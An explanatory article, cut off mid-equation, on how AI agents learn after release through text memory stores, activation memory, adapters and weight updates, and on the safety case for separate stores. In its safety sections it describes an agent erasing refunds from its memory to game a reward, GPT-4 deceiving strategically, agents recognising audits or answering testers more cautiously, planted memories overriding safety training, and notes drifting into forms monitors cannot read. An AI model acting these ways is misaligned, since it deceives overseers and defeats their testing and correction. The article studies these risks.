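# Separate memory stores and weight updates as ways for AI agents to learn after release

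## Where can an agent keep what it learns after release?

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by calling a language model repeatedly. At each step, the model receives a description of the situation and produces the next action, such as a reply to a customer or a database query. Ordinary software carries out the action and passes the result back to the model. Coding assistants that edit files and run tests work this way, and so do many customer-service systems.

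Continual learning is any lasting change in an AI agent that results from what it encounters after release, whichever part of the agent holds the change. An agent that writes itself a note on Monday and reads it on Thursday is a continual learner, and so is one whose developers retrain it every night on the day's conversations. Both may have learned the same thing, but the first keeps it in a note and the second in its weights, which affects who can read it and how hard it is to remove.

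### Why a frozen model forgets

A language model is a neural network whose knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it responds to any input. After training sets the weights, developers usually freeze the model, meaning they stop changing the weights and use the same ones for every user.

The model's response also depends on its context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines as the set of tokens (words or fragments of words) that go into the model when it generates output. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that fit. During a session, the context serves as working memory. The agent can refer back to a customer's complaint from ten minutes ago because the complaint is still in the context.

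When a session ends, the software clears the context window. The session didn't change the weights, so the next one starts from the same state. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant without memory that rediscovers the layout of the same codebase every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. The company may well have a log of Friday's session, but the log has no effect on the model unless someone gives it to the model.

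Du writes the cycle of an agent with memory as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

In the first equation, the model π with weights θ chooses an action *a* at step *t* from the current input *x*, its goals *g*, and what the retrieval step *R* selects from the memory *M*. In the second, an update rule *U* revises the memory using the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward *r*. The weights θ have no time index because they stay the same from step to step, so everything the agent learns goes into *M*. If the model itself were to learn, θ would need an index too. Du also stresses that the equations form a loop in which the agent's actions affect what it writes to memory, which then affects its later actions, so one bad entry can spoil many steps.

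### A fact and a habit

Suppose a mail-order company runs an agent that answers customer messages. When a customer mentions that she has moved, the agent learns a fact, her new address. The agent has also occasionally offered refunds that nobody requested, and customers who got one rated the conversation highly. If the agent begins to offer such refunds more often, it has learned a habit. The company needs the agent to remember the address but probably does not want it to form this habit, or at least would like a person to decide whether it should.

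In a text file, the two might look like this:

```
2026-11-12  Client 4471 has moved. Ship to 18 Harbour Lane.
2026-11-30  Customers give high ratings when I offer a refund before they ask.
```

The first line nearly copies the client's message. The second is a derived memory, a lesson the agent composed from many earlier records, none of which contains that sentence. Du describes a similar case, in which a support agent handles hundreds of returns and condenses them into a rule about who qualifies for express replacement. Du adds that this condensing usually relies on hand-written rules or periodic summaries by a language model, and calls both fragile and hard to validate.

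### Text stores

A memory store is a set of records, usually text, that an agent keeps outside its weights and looks up as it works. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), by the AI memory startup Engram, calls text memory the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge.

The simplest place for an agent to keep what it learns is a file that it reads at the start of every session. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people write build commands, naming conventions and standing rules in files named CLAUDE.md. The software inserts the file into the context as a message after the developer's instructions to the model. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines, because longer files use up context and the model follows them less reliably. It also warns that the model may not strictly follow even a short file. Because the file affects the agent only through the model's reading of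 it, a rule that must hold every time belongs in ordinary program code, which Claude Code also supports.

Claude Code has a second set of files that the agent writes for itself. The agent decides what seems worth saving, such as corrections from the user, working preferences, project deadlines and pointers to outside information. An index file, cut off at 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, loads at the start of each conversation, and the agent opens the longer notes it points to only when it needs them. The notes stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them, whereas the software deletes old session transcripts after a set period.

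Skill files hold procedures. Agent Skills' *What are skills* describes a skill as a folder with a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description. It reads the full instructions when a task matches the description, so a large library takes up little context until the agent uses it. People write many skills by hand, but *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also covers agents that write and revise their own.

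Once a store holds thousands of records, an agent can't read them all and has to retrieve a selection. The most common method converts each record into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the current question in the same way, finds the records with the closest lists, and copies their text into the context. This search can miss relevant records. A user who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, as Du points out, and the log may not resemble the question at all. A company would more likely keep the client's address in an ordinary table with one row per client, which the agent queries by client number.

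Records in a database last until someone deletes them, but they can stop being useful before then. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which classifies agent memory by where it is physically stored, uses the term "functional forgetting" for cases where a record is still in the database but has fallen too low in the search ranking for the agent to ever see it.

### Activation memory

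While a model processes text, it computes large arrays of intermediate numbers called activations. These include keys and values, which let the model refer back to earlier tokens without processing them again. Huang and colleagues note that software normally discards these states at the end of a request. Software can also save them and load them later, and the model then continues as though it had just processed the original text.

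Saved states of this kind are activation memory. Like a text file, they sit outside the weights and last as long as someone keeps the file that holds them, but that file contains only numbers. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, the states work only with the model that produced them, and people can hardly inspect them or edit a single fact in them. If the company saved its November conversations this way, the file would hold the new address, but no clerk could find it and correct it. A memory store can therefore be outside the weights without being readable, and many of the benefits that people expect from one depend on people being able to read it.

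### Adapters and the main weights

A weight update is any change to the model's weights after release. In its basic form it follows the rule

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where *L* measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, ∇*L* gives, for each weight, the direction that would increase the error, and η is the size of the step. Every trained weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the error.

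To train in the new address, developers would write examples that pair a question ("Where do we ship for client 4471?") with the right answer, and train the model on them repeatedly until it gives that answer unaided. This training slightly changes some of the model's weights. No single change contains the address, and the same weights also help produce answers about other clients.

The habit can get in without anyone putting it into words. Suppose the developers use customer ratings as a reward and apply reinforcement learning, which makes whatever the agent did in highly rated conversations more probable. Refund offers are common in those conversations, so refund offers become more probable. The developers may believe that they rewarded good service. In the text file, the agent had to write a sentence about refunds for the lesson to persist in that form, and someone could come across the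 sentence. (A store full of highly rated transcripts could teach the same habit by example, with no such sentence in it, so a text store does not guarantee an explicit rule.)

Instead of changing the whole model, developers can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The common low-rank type adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, about 0.4 per cent as many. The adapter affects every response while it is attached, and lasts until someone detaches or retrains it. Its weights are no easier to interpret than the model's, but developers can remove them as a unit.

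Huang and colleagues divide methods for updating the weights into three types. The first is to train the model on new material while limiting changes to weights that matter for old abilities. The second, model editing, is to look for the weights that carry a single fact and change them. The third, distillation, is to train the model to behave as if a certain text were always in its context, which is one way to move a stored memory into the weights.

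Knowledge stored in the weights is active whenever the model runs, without any lookup, and it may carry over to cases that the training examples did not cover. It lasts until later training overwrites it or someone restores an older copy of the weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes the weights as a good place for stable, well-tested skills that the agent uses often, but a poor place for anything that might need to expire, because an experience spread across the weights is hard to locate again.

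### Fast and slow learning in the brain

Researchers who combine a memory store with weight updates often draw on a theory about the mammalian brain. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) opens with the hippocampus, a brain structure that captures experiences as they happen. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) proposes a similar division for machines, which would adapt quickly by learning from context and improve slowly and stably through weight updates.

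The theory comes from McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. They started from patients such as H.M., who had large parts of his hippocampus surgically removed on both sides of the brain. He kept his intellect and older memories, but could not form new memories of events and had lost those from the weeks and months before the operation. In some severe cases of such damage, the loss reaches back 15 years or more. McClelland and colleagues concluded that new memories depend at first on the hippocampus, and that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, gradually absorbs them, partly because the hippocampus replays them.

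McClelland and colleagues argue that a brain needs two systems because new learning can interfere with old memories. They recount a 1989 simulation by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, based on a classic memory test. In the test, people learn pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel" and then a second list that pairs the same first words with new partners ("locomotive–banana"). People who have mastered the second list still recall more than half of the first. McCloskey and Cohen's neural network lost practically all of the first list before it got a single item of the second right. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

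McClelland and colleagues trained a small network on the properties of eight plants and animals, including a robin and a canary, and then taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they trained it repeatedly on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but also began to treat the other animals, and to a lesser degree the plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. Mixing the penguin in with continued practice on everything else made learning much slower but did almost no damage to what the network already knew. Developers who train an agent hard on one client's new address similarly risk corrupting what it has learned about other clients.

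Interference between new and old learning is hard to remove from a single network without also reducing its ability to generalise. A network generalises because it represents similar things with overlapping patterns, so what it learns about robins also applies to canaries. Because of the same overlap, learning about penguins can corrupt what it has learned about robins.

Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, restated the theory with artificial agents in mind. An animal that survives an encounter with a lion at a watering hole needs to remember the place after that one experience. The hippocampus can do this because it gives each experience its own distinct pattern of activity, even when two experiences are much alike. The neocortex learns in small steps because each experience is only one sample of the world, and small steps average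 over many samples. An animal needs both systems because the neocortex usually learns slowly, while the hippocampus has limited capacity and generalises poorly. The 2016 version also makes the division between them less strict. The neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it has already learned, and the hippocampus supports some generalisation.

The customer-service example fits this scheme fairly well. The agent should learn the address from one mention and keep it separate from every other client's, as a fast system would. The link between refunds and ratings is a pattern across many conversations, which a slow system would extract. But a text store can hold both, as the file does in its two lines, so an agent's split between store and weights need not match the brain's split between fast and slow systems.

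### Where the analogy fails

In the theory of McClelland and colleagues, the hippocampus stores an event by changing the strengths of connections between neurons. This makes it a neural network with learned weights, and nobody can read what it stores by inspecting it. Its closest engineering counterpart would be a quickly trained adapter, while a folder of text files resembles it only in speed. The theory gives a good reason to separate fast learning from slow learning, but no reason to expect the fast part to be readable.

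McClelland and colleagues suppose that the hippocampus keeps only a compressed pattern, which McNaughton had earlier called a "summary sketch", while the experience itself consists of activity spread widely over the neocortex. To recall the event, the hippocampus has to reactivate that wider activity. By contrast, the line about client 4471 is stored whole in one place, and a clerk who has never used the agent can understand it.

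Downes (2026), in *What is agent memory?*, objects to the comparison because people never stop learning. In a human, "the model is the memory", and the only separate read-write stores are outside the brain, such as sticky notes, textbooks and alarm clocks. McClelland and colleagues also assume that every act of processing adjusts the neocortex a little. But Downes gives no role to a second, faster learning system inside the brain, which is hard to reconcile with patients like H.M. Downes is still right that people keep learning. Even people with severe hippocampal damage get better over several sessions at tracing a figure that they see in a mirror, because their slow learning still works. A frozen model with no store does not improve at anything from one session to the next. Adding a text store gives it a fast system, but the slow one stays off.

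## Why would a separate store be safer?

An agent with a text store can learn for months while its weights stay exactly as its developers tested them. The case for calling this safer than weight updates rests on six premises:

1. People can read what the agent has learned.
2. They can change one item without disturbing the others.
3. They can delete an item, and its influence on the agent disappears with it.
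4. They can detach the whole store and get back the agent that the developers tested.
5. They can return the store to an earlier state.
6. The tested model stays as it was while the store grows, so the results of its safety tests still apply.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. For example, a company may be able to read its agent's notes easily but fail to delete a customer's address completely because a copy survives in a summary. Premise 6 is the most doubtful because, although the weights stay fixed, the model's behaviour also depends on what it reads, and the store changes what it reads.

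Removing something an agent has learned is much harder when it is in the weights than when it is in a separate store. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), someone can delete a harmful document that an agent retrieves, but if training has put a harmful pattern into the weights, developers have to alter the weights themselves. The article likens this to brain surgery, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) adds that a written lesson and a weight change may carry the same skill, but people can delete, trace and undo only the written lesson.

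That claim is too strong for adapters. Developers can detach an adapter or reload last week's copy, so premises 4 and 5 hold about as well for an adapter as for a store. But developers can't read what an adapter contains, and they have no reliable way to remove one client's address from it without changing the rest.

Not every store comes with software for these operations, either. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 66 deal with forgetting and 27 offer any kind of rollback. Some of those 27 only restore a stored fact. Even fewer deal with undoing what an agent has already done in the outside world. If the mail-order agent has sent forty refunds because of a bad note, restoring last week's notes does not recover the money.

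### DeChant's four principles

DeChant (2025) made an early case for separate, manageable memory in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*. Episodic memory here means an agent's records of particular events it took part in, such as Tuesday's conversation with client 4471, as opposed to general facts. DeChant proposed four principles for building it safely.

Users should be able to interpret an agent's memories. Agents will increasingly work where nobody is watching, so people will depend on these records to find out what an agent did, which they need to know before they can explain why. Text, images and video are the easiest to interpret, but DeChant expects raw recordings to be too bulky and accepts compressed formats if the system can reliably summarise them and answer questions such as "what was different this time?" This requirement is weaker than premise 1.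 Activation memory could meet it if a model described the memory accurately, but people would then have to trust the description.

Users should also be able to add and delete memories. Deleting them can protect privacy and trade secrets. Choosing an agent's memories can also influence what it does next, because it may build its plans from remembered episodes. A user could delete an episode that the agent should not repeat, or add one it never experienced, as an example to follow or avoid. A company with many agents could give them all the same memories to keep their behaviour uniform.

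A memory can be completely deleted only if it separates cleanly from the rest of the system, so DeChant's third principle is that users should be able to isolate and detach memories. DeChant accepts that detachable memory may be less capable than human memory, and suggests that an external store with retrieval is the most straightforward design for an agent based on a language model.

DeChant's fourth principle is that agents should not edit their own memories. An agent should leave existing memories intact and not add any of its own. Suppose the mail-order company rewards its agent for making few unrequested refunds, and the agent reports the number from memory. It could earn the reward by erasing refunds from its memory while making as many as before. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to encourage.

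DeChant notes some tension between this rule and users' freedom to add and delete. The two are compatible only if the software can distinguish a user's edits from an agent's. This is difficult when an agent works with its user's file permissions, as coding agents often do.

### Information that nobody has published

DeChant also argues that an agent's own history is the easiest information to keep from it. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data or try to remove it from the weights, but even if they succeed, an agent with internet access may find the material anyway, and it can pick up a new skill from a few examples. But nobody has published the agent's history. If the only copy is in a store that people manage, they can choose which parts the agent sees. For instance, an agent with no record of its past safety audits has little chance of working out when they usually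 happen.

The argument assumes that the separate store holds the only copy of the information. The mail-order agent's refunds also appear in the order system and in customers' emails, and an agent with access to those could reconstruct much of what someone had removed from its notes. A coding agent leaves a similar record in the version history of the code. To withhold an episode, the company would have to restrict these other records too. If it had already trained the episode into the weights, it would also face the problem of removing information from a trained model.

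### The risks that come with memory

DeChant lists four risks of episodic memory, most of which apply wherever the agent keeps it.

- **Deception.** To keep up a complicated lie over weeks, an agent has to remember both what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally in a simulation, deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a text scratchpad for its reasoning. This is weak evidence about lasting memory, because a scratchpad also gives the model room to think.
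- **Unwanted retention.** A household robot's memories could let one member of a family spy on the others, and companies or governments might want them too. Readable storage makes this worse, since a file that an auditor can read is also a file that a thief can read.
- **Unpredictability.** Nobody can know before release which memories an agent will collect or how it will use them. DeChant imagines a robot that watches its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. Later, when it needs sugar to bake cookies, it walks into the neighbour's flat, because it never understood that the owner had asked permission.
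- **Situational awareness.** This is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. Memory makes an agent better informed about its work, but it could also help a badly behaved agent to recognise audits and evade them.

Unpredictability counts against premise 6. DeChant points out that a few hundred examples in a model's context can override its safety training, and suggests that retrieved memories could do the same, by accident or because an attacker planted them. This could happen while the weights were still identical to the tested ones. DeChant conceded in 2025 that many of these risks had not yet appeared in deployed models.

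### When safety testing no longer comes last

Companies usually train a model to behave safely, test it, and then release it with its weights frozen. In the sequence of posts *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Rohan Subramani and colleagues call this a last-mover advantage because no later learning can undo the safety work. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), argues that learning after release removes that advantage.

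The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the problem. CodeBot's weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, testers confirm that it refuses to write malware. Over the next six months, it talks to security researchers and learns more about exploiting software flaws. It also learns that users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, so it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and answer those more cautiously than others. Although nobody has attacked CodeBot, the original test results no longer describe the current model. Frequent retesting would not fully solve this, because CodeBot could learn from the tests as well.

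The weights that CodeBot updates also hold its safety training, and nothing prevents updates from changing it. Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a less obvious failure, in which a model learns to refuse requests based on its current understanding of ideas such as "deception" or "harm". If later learning shifts those ideas, the refusal may no longer trigger even though nothing has weakened it. Changing weights also cause difficulty for research methods, since many techniques for evaluation and alignment assume a single, static base model, as Chan said in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML.

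The Oxford article excludes memory and document retrieval from this problem because they don't change the weights. But the story about refusals is nearly as plausible with a notes file. CodeBot could write down that people who claim to be security professionals are usually telling the truth, then read that note before every later request.

Subramani and colleagues say that stored memories make an agent harder to test. Automated tools can put a model through thousands of scenarios before release, but at that point it has none of the memories it will later act on. Testers could give it an artificial memory of the right size, but it would be much harder to imitate the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work, in which a complaint leads to a workaround and the workaround to a general rule. Testing copies of the agent at intervals after release would avoid this problem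 but would be expensive.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data would also protect less, since an agent could learn it after release. An attacker could feed the material in one piece at a time, which is harder to catch than a complete dataset submitted for training. A text store has a clear advantage here because a filter can check both what the agent saw and what it kept.

### Legible and bounded updates

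Subramani and colleagues judge learned updates by how legible and how bounded they are. An update is legible, rather than inscrutable, if a person can read its content directly, and bounded if it cannot take the agent arbitrarily far from the version the developers tested. They expect every risk they discuss to be much more severe when updates are inscrutable and unbounded. They are cautiously optimistic that tests without realistic memories will be good enough for agents whose updates are text-based and sufficiently bounded.

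Storing updates as text makes them readable, but it doesn't automatically limit how much they can change the agent's behaviour. If an agent may write any instruction into its notes, capping the file's length doesn't solve this, because a single line such as "approve every refund" can change its behaviour more than a thousand addresses do. Conversely, developers could produce a bounded update that nobody can read by training an adapter under a strict limit on how far its answers may depart from the original model's. A text store does make rollback easy, since removing the notes restores the tested agent, but rollback helps only once someone has noticed that the agent has drifted.

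The Oxford article proposes drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state and to be retested if it strayed further, though it says nobody has fully developed them. For an agent with a separate store, that distance would have to be measured in behaviour, because the weights would not change.

Subramani and colleagues care about legibility mainly because they expect learning to change agents' goals as well as their knowledge. Before release, developers can choose training material that encourages good conduct. After release, agents learn from their jobs, which have their own incentives. People in sales often become more manipulative, and people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time. The mail-order agent's refund habit is a mild example of the same effect.

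An agent may also change its goals by thinking about them. If being helpful conflicts with being harmless, it might conclude that one matters more. An agent with memory can keep that conclusion, and if many agents share the store, the conclusion reaches all of them. When the conclusion is a sentence in a file, a person or monitoring program has some chance of catching it.

Text is more dangerous than weights in one respect. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, it can copy them and start another agent that reads them, without stealing any weights. Subramani and colleagues still worry more about opaque memories that many agents share. They hope companies will not publicly release agents with unbounded updates, though they think the hardest research tasks may require changes to the weights.

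### Agents that rewrite their own notes

Current products conflict with DeChant's fourth principle. In Claude Code, the agent takes its own notes by default, and the software reminds it to merge or drop stale entries when the index of notes nears its size limit, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. For developers who build their own agents, Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes commands that let the model create, change, rename and delete files, and suggests a prompt telling the model that it may delete files that are no longer relevant. In Anthropic's hosted service, agents can write to a store unless the developer makes it read-only, according to *Using agent memory*. All these products satisfy DeChant's other principles fairly well, because people can read, edit and delete the notes.

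*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason to let agents tidy up their memory stores. It argues that a store that only grows fills with duplicates, outdated advice, overly general lessons and contradictions, which then turn up in retrieval. If client 4471 moves twice, such a store keeps all three addresses. The paper proposes software between the agent and the store that decides whether to add, merge, replace, quarantine or reject each new item.

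DeChant's strict rule would also rule out derived memories, such as the line about refunds and high ratings. The agent could have that line in its memory only if a person wrote it.

### Would an append-only log resolve the conflict?

Software can add entries to an append-only log but cannot change or remove existing ones. By itself, such a log stops an agent from falsifying earlier records, but it doesn't reduce the clutter and can preserve mistakes. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies a loop in which an agent retrieves some records, answers a question and appends its answer as a new record, so that later answers increasingly rest on its own earlier ones. Marking records helped only when the marks tracked which records were true. They did not in this loop, because the agent's own entries were about as accurate as the material it had read allowed.

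*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system from Amazon that keeps a permanent log separate from what the model reads. Only the software around the model writes to the log, which contains every message, action and result. Before each call to the model, the software builds a view of the log in which summaries can replace long stretches of conversation. To take an agent back to an earlier turn, the software adds an entry marking the rewind and restores the files the agent had changed, but it cannot undo web requests already sent. The abandoned turns disappear from the model's view but stay in the log.

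L3M lets agents edit some of what they learn. Each agent has its own copy of a set of files that includes long-term memories. It can change that copy freely, and version-control software keeps the history. New agents start from a shared original, and only a person can publish an agent's improvements there. So Eisenach and colleagues apply DeChant's fourth principle to the record of events and to shared lessons, but relax it for an agent's private notes.

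A log that nobody can alter conflicts with the principle that users can delete memories. In L3M, the log survives even after operators have retired an agent and deleted its other memories. If a customer asks the mail-order company to erase her address, a permanent log of every message makes that difficult. Ding and colleagues note that an append-only log lets people replay the past, but deleting old entries breaks the chain that shows where later ones came from.

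Anthropic's hosted service lets an agent rewrite its notes but saves every change as a separate version. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the log also shows which agent and session a memory came from. Saved versions cannot be altered, though developers can honour a deletion request by blanking out a version's content while keeping the record of who changed it and when. Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days, except recent versions of notes still in use, so a company that discovers a problem after three months may lack the evidence unless it exported copies.

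Some designs check changes to memory before they take effect. *MemTxn* (2026) treats a memory update like a database transaction. It checks whether a cited passage supports the proposed memory, and restores the earlier state if the update fails. *MutMem* (2026) uses cryptographic signatures to authorise changes in how strongly a record counts in retrieval. This matters even in append-only storage, where an agent could otherwise make a record hard to retrieve without changing its text. A signature proves who approved a change, but the change may still be a mistake.

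An append-only log therefore resolves DeChant's worry about reward hacking, provided that whoever scores the agent counts refunds in the log and ignores the agent's notes. The log does less to keep the agent's behaviour safe, because the agent acts on its notes. If the agent deletes its note to ask a manager before offering a refund, anyone who checks the log will see the deletion, but until someone checks, customers will keep getting refunds that no manager approved.

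## Can people read what the agent has learned?

The mail-order company can open its agent's notes and read the line about refunds and high ratings. For a text store, the premise that people can read what the agent has learned therefore looks safe. But it bundles together three claims that can come apart:

- A person can understand each entry.
- The store holds everything the agent has learned.
- The entries tell a reader what the agent will do.

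Anyone can understand the line about refunds. But the agent may also have learned from imitating old transcripts to apologise at length, and the file doesn't mention apologies. If the agent never retrieves the line about refunds, or reads it and ignores it, a manager who relies on the file will expect refunds that the agent doesn't issue.

How far the claims hold depends on four features of the agent's design:

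| Feature | Easier to inspect | Harder to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Sentences in a file | Long lists of numbers |
| Retrieval | The agent looks up client 4471 by client number | A search over embeddings picks the records |
| Modularity | People can detach the memory from the model | Training spreads the memory through the weights |
| Usage | The agent mentions a note in its written reasoning before acting on it | The note affects the reply without any mention |

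Many memory databases hold readable text but choose records by comparing embeddings, so someone can read a record without being able to tell why the agent received it.

Frozen weights help most with completeness, because whatever the agent learns must be stored outside the model, though not necessarily in the memory file. If a coding agent settles on a way of handling payments, the decision stays in the code, and the agent will find it there in the next session even if nobody wrote a note. Summaries cause a different gap, because they can outlast the records they were based on, and then nobody can check the lessons they contain.

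### What developers know about their agents' notes

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents. Eleven rarely read their instruction files in full once the files had grown, and could not confirm which rules the agent followed. One opened the memory list of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found more than a thousand lines. Seven had tried asking the agent to repeat what it remembered, but that gave them only the agent's own account. When another developer asked the agent why it had broken a rule, it apologised, promised to fix the mistake, and then made it again.

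Zhang and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 132 people, in three groups of 44, built two web applications over four sessions with the same coding agent. In the automatic group, the agent managed its own memory, and participants could read a summary and ask for changes. In the shared-file group, participants and the agent both edited a text file, which the software put into the agent's context in full at every turn. The last group used MemoSync, a system that asks for approval before storing a note and lists the notes it plans to use for each request. It also marks where the agent cites those notes and checks afterwards whether the agent followed them.

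| Average result | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the content the agent had stored | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
| Match between stored content and what the developer wanted stored | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Gap between believed and actual use of a note, on a 1–5 scale | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Times the developer inspected the memory, over four sessions | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |

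The people who had the shared file knew least about what their agent remembered, even though they could read everything in it. They inspected the file only about twice a session, and Zhang and colleagues think these people lost track of it as it grew.

The accuracy figures, though, only measure how much participants underestimated the agent's memory. After each session, participants saw a list of every stored note and rated how completely and accurately the agent remembered each one. The agent had stored every note in full, so the right answer was always the top mark. A participant who trusted the agent blindly would have scored 100 per cent. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of the systems stops people from believing in memories that the agent doesn't have.

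The figures on how the agent used its notes are better evidence about prediction. Participants rated how far the agent had applied each note, and a language model rated how far the finished code reflected what the participants had wanted. The two ratings differed by less than half a point on average in every group, so even people with the plain file were not far wrong, and MemoSync roughly halved the difference. But code can match a note that the agent never used, for instance when the note recommends what the model would have done anyway.

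MemoSync's check after each request only partly addresses this problem. It distinguishes notes the agent says it followed from violations found in a separate review of the conversation. In one demonstration, a stored rule requires prices to be recorded in whole cents, but the agent enters 12.5 for a $12.50 order. The review catches the error even though the agent never cited the rule. However, the reviewer is the same kind of model as the agent and may share some of its blind spots.

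The experiment suggests that people read notes more often when the software shows them a few relevant ones, but MemoSync combines several features, and the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. Participants who used MemoSync inspected the memory at least eight times as often as the others but reported no more workload. Nine developers who then used it for a week on their own projects were less patient, and some asked for fewer confirmations.

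### Does a note predict what the agent will do?

Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, tested how agents that operate websites respond to a short memory. The memory gave useful guidance for the task, gave plausible but wrong guidance, or came from a different task on the same site. The agent saw it at the first step only, at every step, or only after taking a few actions. The researchers compared each run with one that started from the same state without any memory, to see where the two diverged.

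The effect of a memory on an agent can be divided into three stages. During entry, the memory changes an action. During propagation, that change affects later actions. During recovery, the agent returns to a correct path after the memory has caused an error.

On 77 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, the five models followed the wrong memory's first recommendation in 63 to 72 per cent of cases when they could see it at every step. After following it, they completed 17 to 31 per cent of those tasks, against 23 to 49 per cent of the same tasks without a memory. The loss was 2.1 percentage points for the weakest model and 25.5 for Qwen3.5-27B, which had the highest success rate to begin with. For the three weakest models, the loss could be due to chance. Two of the models, after leaving their original path, returned to it only 7 to 15 per cent of the time with a wrong memory,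 against 27 to 42 per cent with a helpful one.

A person who found one of these wrong notes could therefore predict that the agent would obey it at first, and would be right about two times in three. They could not tell from the text alone how much harm would follow, because that depended on the model and on when the agent saw the note. With Qwen3.5-27B, the same wrong note did significantly more harm when it was visible at every step than when it appeared only once.

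Chen and colleagues had picked the 77 tasks because memory affected their outcome, which could exaggerate the results, so they built 231 longer tasks, each with a trap designed in advance. On these, a wrong note at every step cut the success rate by 9.5 to 26 points, and a helpful one raised it by 25 to 31. A note from an unrelated task changed it by less than 3 points. Moving the note from the developer's instructions to the bottom of each web page made almost no difference. A warning to verify the note before acting removed 17.2 points of the damage that wrong notes did to Qwen3.5-27B, but also 11 points of the benefit from helpful notes.

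These experiments covered only web browsing and used wrong notes that people and models wrote to mislead. Ordinary notes may affect success much less. When the researchers used memories generated automatically from past runs on 684 WebArena tasks, one model's success fell by 1.9 points and another's rose by 1.7.

The experiment's method also points to an advantage of text stores. Developers can find out what a note does by deleting it, running the agent again from the same starting point, and comparing the results. The mail-order company could do this for the line about refunds in an afternoon. If the lesson were in the weights along with a thousand others, the company would have to retrain the model without it to make the same comparison.

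Readable notes help only if the reader recognises a bad one. Das, Tay and colleagues found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) that checking stored notes misses some harmful ones.

### Notes written for another copy of the model

Text can also become harder to read while remaining text. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that agents could learn on the job without weight updates if they wrote better notes, and sketches a way to train them to do so. When a model finishes a task, it writes notes. A fresh copy then attempts a series of tasks with those notes, most of them similar to the original and some very different. The reward for the notes is roughly

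$$R = \sum_i S_i(m) - \lambda\,|m|$$

where *m* is the set of notes, *S*ᵢ is the fresh copy's score on task *i*, |*m*| is the length of the notes, and λ is the penalty for each additional token. The different tasks teach the model when to ignore its notes. The penalty keeps the notes from outgrowing the context window.

Nothing in this reward depends on whether a person can read the notes. The only reader who counts is another copy of the same model, which is likely to understand the same abbreviations. Under enough pressure, the mail-order agent's two lines might turn into something like this:

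```
4471>18HbrLn; rfd<ask:rtg+
```

A clerk could still work that out, but perhaps nobody could after many more rounds of training, with hundreds of entries that refer to each other. The essay mentions a risk of "very dense, difficult to read memories". It presents the training method as an untested sketch, so nobody has yet measured whether or how quickly the notes would become harder to read. Developers could try to prevent this by having a person or an unrelated model use the notes during training, and rewarding only notes that such a reader understands. The notes would then be longer, and developers would have to pay for the extra tokens.

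### Cartridges

A Cartridge is a memory that people can detach from the model but can't read. It is a trained form of activation memory. When a model processes a long document, the keys and values it computes take up a great deal of space. According to Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, a Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens. They replace these keys and values with a much smaller set, which they find by training:

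1. The software splits the documents into chunks, and the model quizzes itself about each one. This produces a large number of artificial conversations.
2. The model reads a chunk and predicts each next token of the conversations about it.
3. The same model makes the predictions again with the Cartridge in place of the chunk. Training adjusts the numbers in the Cartridge until the two sets of predictions match as closely as possible. The model's weights stay frozen.

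In symbols, training looks for the Cartridge *Z* that minimises

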